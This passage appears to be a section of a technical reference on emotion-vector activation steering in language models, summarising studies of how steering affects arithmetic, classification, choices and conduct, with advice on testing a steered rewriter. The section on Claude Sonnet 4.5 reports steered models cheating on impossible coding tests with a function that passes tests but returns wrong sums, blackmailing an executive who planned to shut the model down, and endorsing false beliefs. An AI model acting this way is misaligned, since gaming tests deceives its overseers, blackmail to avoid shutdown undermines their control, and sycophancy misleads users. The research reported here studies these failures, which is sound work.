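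The two effects can also mix, because a steered model that solves a problem step by step reads the emotional steps it has written. Emotional context alone may have little effect, at least on choices. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had four models imagine an emotional scene and then play a gambling game, in which the player learns over 100 rounds which of four decks of cards pays off. The emotion had no significant effect on average, although in some set-ups anger made the models less sensitive to losses.

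### Arithmetic under sentiment steering

Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured this effect most directly in *Steering Under Compression*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B along a vector for positive or negative sentiment and tested them on neutral GSM8K exercises in sets of 200. They compared the models at the steering strength that shifted each model's text by a fixed share, usually half, of the largest shift they could get. At that strength, the models' accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower than without steering.

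The true loss is probably somewhat larger, because the procedure favored strengths that did little damage. If a model lost ten points or more at half the largest shift, the procedure moved on to 40% and then 30%.

Their first test, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, did not detect the damage. They applied the vector only at the newest token, and a model that answers with a single letter has only one such token, so its score stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all tokens instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A test of reasoning therefore has to make the model write at some length, or the steering has little chance to affect the answer.

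The steering method also affects how well the model reasons. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods for making Llama-3.3-70B more compassionate, a trait close to an emotional tone. At the recommended strengths, the model stayed within about three points of its unsteered MMLU score with one method, lost four points with another and lost about seven with the third. At higher strengths, the third method could lower the score to below 25%.

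### Steering valence, arousal and dominance

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that mild steering can improve reasoning. Its method, E-STEER, replaces named emotions with scales for valence, arousal and dominance, each from −10 to 10.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and compared its features for pairs of prompts that contained the same task but different emotional labels. For each scale, they started from the 50 features that changed most and kept those that changed consistently across pairs. The features give a direction d, and the program adds

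α × (setting / maximum setting) × (length of h) × (d / length of d)

to the hidden state h. It can add the terms for all three scales at once, so a user could in principle ask for text that is unpleasant, calm and powerless.

The tests covered logic puzzles, programming and mathematics. Accuracy followed an upside-down U on every scale, with the best results at moderate settings:

| Scale | Best setting | Gain over neutral |
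|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive, closer to neutral on harder tasks | 3.4% on average |
| Arousal | +3 | 4.7% |
| Dominance | −6 on easier tasks, about +3 on harder ones | Up to 14.5% |

These gains are relative, so they look larger than they would in percentage points. In a repeat of the logic test, accuracy rose from 57.5% at neutral valence to 60.7% at +3 and +6, a gain of 3.2 percentage points that the paper gives as 5.6%. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it rose from 54.5% to 57.1%. Gains of this size could be partly luck. With 500 questions, for example, a score has a standard error of about two percentage points. The best of several settings will also usually beat neutral by a little even if steering does nothing.

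The losses are larger than the gains and better supported. On the logic test, the gap between the best and worst valence settings was 34.1% of the average score. If the average was around 50%, that gap is about 17 points, and only about three of those are improvement over neutral. When Sun and colleagues replaced the emotion features with random ones, the gap shrank to 3.4% of the average. E-STEER scales every push to the length of the hidden state, so the size of the push alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

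Part of the drop in scores at negative valence may come from unfinished answers rather than worse reasoning. Qwen gave a readable answer within the length limit about a third more often at positive valence than at negative valence, and an unfinished solution scores zero even if its reasoning is sound.

Strong emotions lie far from the settings that helped, which is a problem for a rewriter. The coordinates for sadness quoted at the start of this reference would be roughly −9, −4 and −7 on E-STEER's scales. A program that aimed for them would steer the model close to the negative end of the valence scale, where accuracy was poor. Negative valence also made the model's stories more concise, according to the model that judged them. That may suit a sad story, but shortening an exercise would mostly remove content.

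The best valence depended on the task. A simple agent that planned tasks and used tools succeeded most often at a valence of −3, while the model did better on single-answer tasks at positive valence. The agent's success rate also varied far more, with a gap between the best and worst valence settings of 145% of the average. An agent calls the model many times, so an early error can spoil later steps.

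### Small pushes and removed directions

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how very weak steering affects the way a model reads. They steered two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, while the models classified texts as positive or negative. The steering vector was the average of four pleasant emotions minus the average of four unpleasant ones. They applied it to the tokens of the text but not to the instruction.

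The table shows how far steering moved the larger model's answer on tweets, measured in the log-odds of "positive" against "negative".

| Push, as a share of the hidden state's length | Emotion vector | Cleaned emotion vector | Median of 50 random vectors | Strongest random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.240 | 0.027 | 0.118 |
| 2.5% | 0.138 | 0.603 | 0.067 | 0.298 |
| 5% | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

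A shift of 1.214 multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so a 5% push toward pleasant emotions would make a model that was undecided about a tweet 77% sure that it was positive. Steering the source text can therefore change how a rewriter interprets it, which is another reason not to steer those tokens. Khan and colleagues measure shifts in the answer and don't convert them into a loss of accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy when they removed emotion from the hidden states. The eight emotion vectors add up to zero, so they span a space of at most seven dimensions. Full removal subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies in this space.

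The researchers compared removing the emotion space with removing random spaces that also had seven dimensions. Hidden states have larger components along the emotion directions, so removing the emotion space took away more of their squared length than removing a random space did, 6 times as much in the small model and 23 times as much in the larger one. In a second comparison, the researchers removed only a fraction of the emotion space, chosen so that both changes were the same size.

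| Accuracy on 600 tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Whole emotion space removed | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Random space removed | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Emotion space removed, same size as random | 84.0% | 85.9% |

In the first comparison, removing emotion appeared to cause a loss of more than nine points, while removing something random caused a loss of less than one. When the two spaces were the same size, removing the emotion space caused a loss only 2.4 and 1.1 points larger in the two models than removing a random one. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, which could be due to chance.

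Even the small extra loss is weak evidence about reasoning. More than half of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets lies inside the emotion space, so removing that space takes away information needed for this task, though an exercise about chocolate bars might not require it. The result is relevant to the training penalties discussed in an earlier section, which ignore changes inside an emotion subspace. Such a penalty would also ignore changes in whether a text is favorable or critical.

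### Choices and conduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one test of how steering affects a model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, while they steered the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

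The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could say so or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. As they increased the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 of the average hidden-state length, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from about 65% to 10%. These opposite effects are hard to explain as general damage to the model.

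One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. At a strength of 0.05 toward "desperate", the model wrote a function that checks whether ten of the numbers are evenly spaced and, if they are, applies a formula to the whole list. The function would return a wrong sum if a number further along broke the pattern. The model's commentary showed no visible desperation, so a check of its tone would have missed the cheating. Steering away from "calm" instead made the emotion easy to see ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), and the model cheated just as often on this task.

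In a third test, the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of runs when steered toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and in none when steered toward "calm". Steering toward anger had its greatest effect at about 0.025. At 0.1, the angry model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. This is perhaps the clearest case of strong steering disrupting a plan.

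Steering toward the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more willing to agree with false claims, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely expressed doubt, but steering it toward "loving" at a strength of 0.1 made it encourage the belief.

None of these tests involved rewriting. They matter most when the same steered model also answers questions or runs code, as a customer service system might. For a model that only rewrites text, the coding result suggests that steering could change how carefully the model works without changing how the text sounds.

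### Open models

Other researchers have repeated the first part of this work, extracting the vectors, on open models. Besides Hollowell's study of Gemma 2, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracts vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Gemotions* repeats the procedure with 171,000 stories on a version of Gemma4-31B that stores each weight in four bits. Such compression seems to change the vectors little, since Bhandari and Wade found a cosine similarity of at least 0.945 between vectors from the full and four-bit versions of four models.

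Results differ on how much a vector needs to be cleaned by removing the patterns of neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results with and without cleaning. In the Qwen2.5 models, a single direction accounted for 99% of the variation among neutral texts and dominated the emotion vectors. Without cleaning, the vector in the table above had less effect than the strongest random vector, and with cleaning it had about twice as much.

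Whether steering changes choices also depends on the model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested seven open models with two imaginary zones, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0". Each model first described both zones without steering. The researchers then ran that text through the model again and applied a pleasant or unpleasant vector only at the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

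The text was identical in every condition, so its wording can't explain a difference. The conditions differed in the model's *cache*, the stored results of its calculations for earlier tokens, which it uses to process later ones. In five of the seven models, pleasant steering clearly made the zone more attractive and unpleasant steering clearly made it less attractive. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, pleasant steering multiplied the odds of choosing the steered zone by nearly six. The effect was unclear in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

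Switching the steering off just before each number probably helps a rewriter, but it doesn't return the model to its unsteered state, because the model still draws on the cached results for every steered token so far.

Berg and Kaiser also asked the models to repeat an earlier passage word for word, a task close to what a rewriter does with the facts of an exercise. As the dose increased, accuracy stayed roughly constant in five models and fell in Gemma and Mistral-Small-24B.

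The researchers had capped the steering dose for each model beforehand. At the cap, at least 75% of the steered passages had to pass a simple check for very short, repetitive or monotonous text. The passages also had to show a measurable shift in valence when the model reread them without steering. If no shift appeared, the researchers used the highest coherent dose. The caps ranged from 15% of the typical hidden-state length for Gemma to 70% for Mistral. Recall worsened in both Gemma and Mistral, so passing the coherence check doesn't guarantee that a model can still copy a text.

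### Training toward a warm tone

Changing a model's weights to produce a tone can have similar side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot answers. GPT-4o had rewritten these answers to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content exactly the same.

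The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract is well above these averages and presumably comes from the worst conditions.

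Errors in the rewrites probably didn't cause the drop in performance. The researchers checked only 50 rewrites, and even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. But they also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models performed about as well as the originals or better, although a rewriting model can make mistakes whether it is making text warmer or colder.

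The instructions suggest a better explanation, which is that a model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the instructions, which ask for answers that acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. The "loving" vector had the same effect on Claude without any training, which fits this explanation.

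Most of this would not have shown up on standard tests. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU barely changed, except that the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Asking for warmth in the prompt also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The finding applies mainly to chatbots that adopt a tone in everything they write, since a model trained only to rewrite text never has to answer a medical question.

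### What to test besides tone

Anyone who steers a rewriter should give the steered model tasks with known answers, with the same vector, α, layer and token positions as in the rewriting. Three kinds of task cover most of the problems above:

- **Arithmetic.** The model solves plain exercises and writes out its steps. It is worth counting unfinished answers separately and reading some that the scoring program marked wrong. Bhandari and Wade had to correct 1,644 scores because their program couldn't read certain answers.
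- **Copying.** The model repeats an exercise word for word. This needs no judge, because a program can compare the two texts.
- **Facts under pressure.** The model answers factual questions, once plainly and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user. This matters if the model will also talk to people.

If steering changes the result on one exercise in ten, it takes nearly 900 exercises to reliably detect a three-point drop in accuracy. The unsteered comparison has to use the same version of the model, because reducing the model's precision can lower accuracy far more than steering did. Without steering, Mistral-7B solved 54.5% of the exercises at full precision and 36.5% in four-bit form.

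As in the procedure for setting α, the control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, added in the same places. If the model solves 87% of the exercises without steering, 86% with a random vector and 81% with the sadness vector, about one point of the loss comes from adding any vector of that length, and the other five come from the sadness vector's direction. A single random vector isn't enough, since the strongest of the 50 in the tweet experiment had more than four times the effect of the median. Around 20 random vectors give a usable range.

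Random vectors are a lenient control because most of them correspond to little that the model represents. Berg and Kaiser therefore also tested vectors for ordinary contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor and large versus small. If a vector for "large" hurts arithmetic as much as one for sadness does, emotion isn't the cause.

Their method can also separate the two questions raised at the start of this section. Researchers can save the reasoning that the model wrote under steering, then have the model reread it and answer without steering. Errors that remain come from what the steered model wrote, and the rest come from its altered hidden states.

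A rewriter can pass all of these tests and still turn a daily figure into a total, so the rewrites also need fidelity checks. The tests are most useful when a rewrite fails those checks, because they help show whether to lower α, build a cleaner vector or stop steering the source text.
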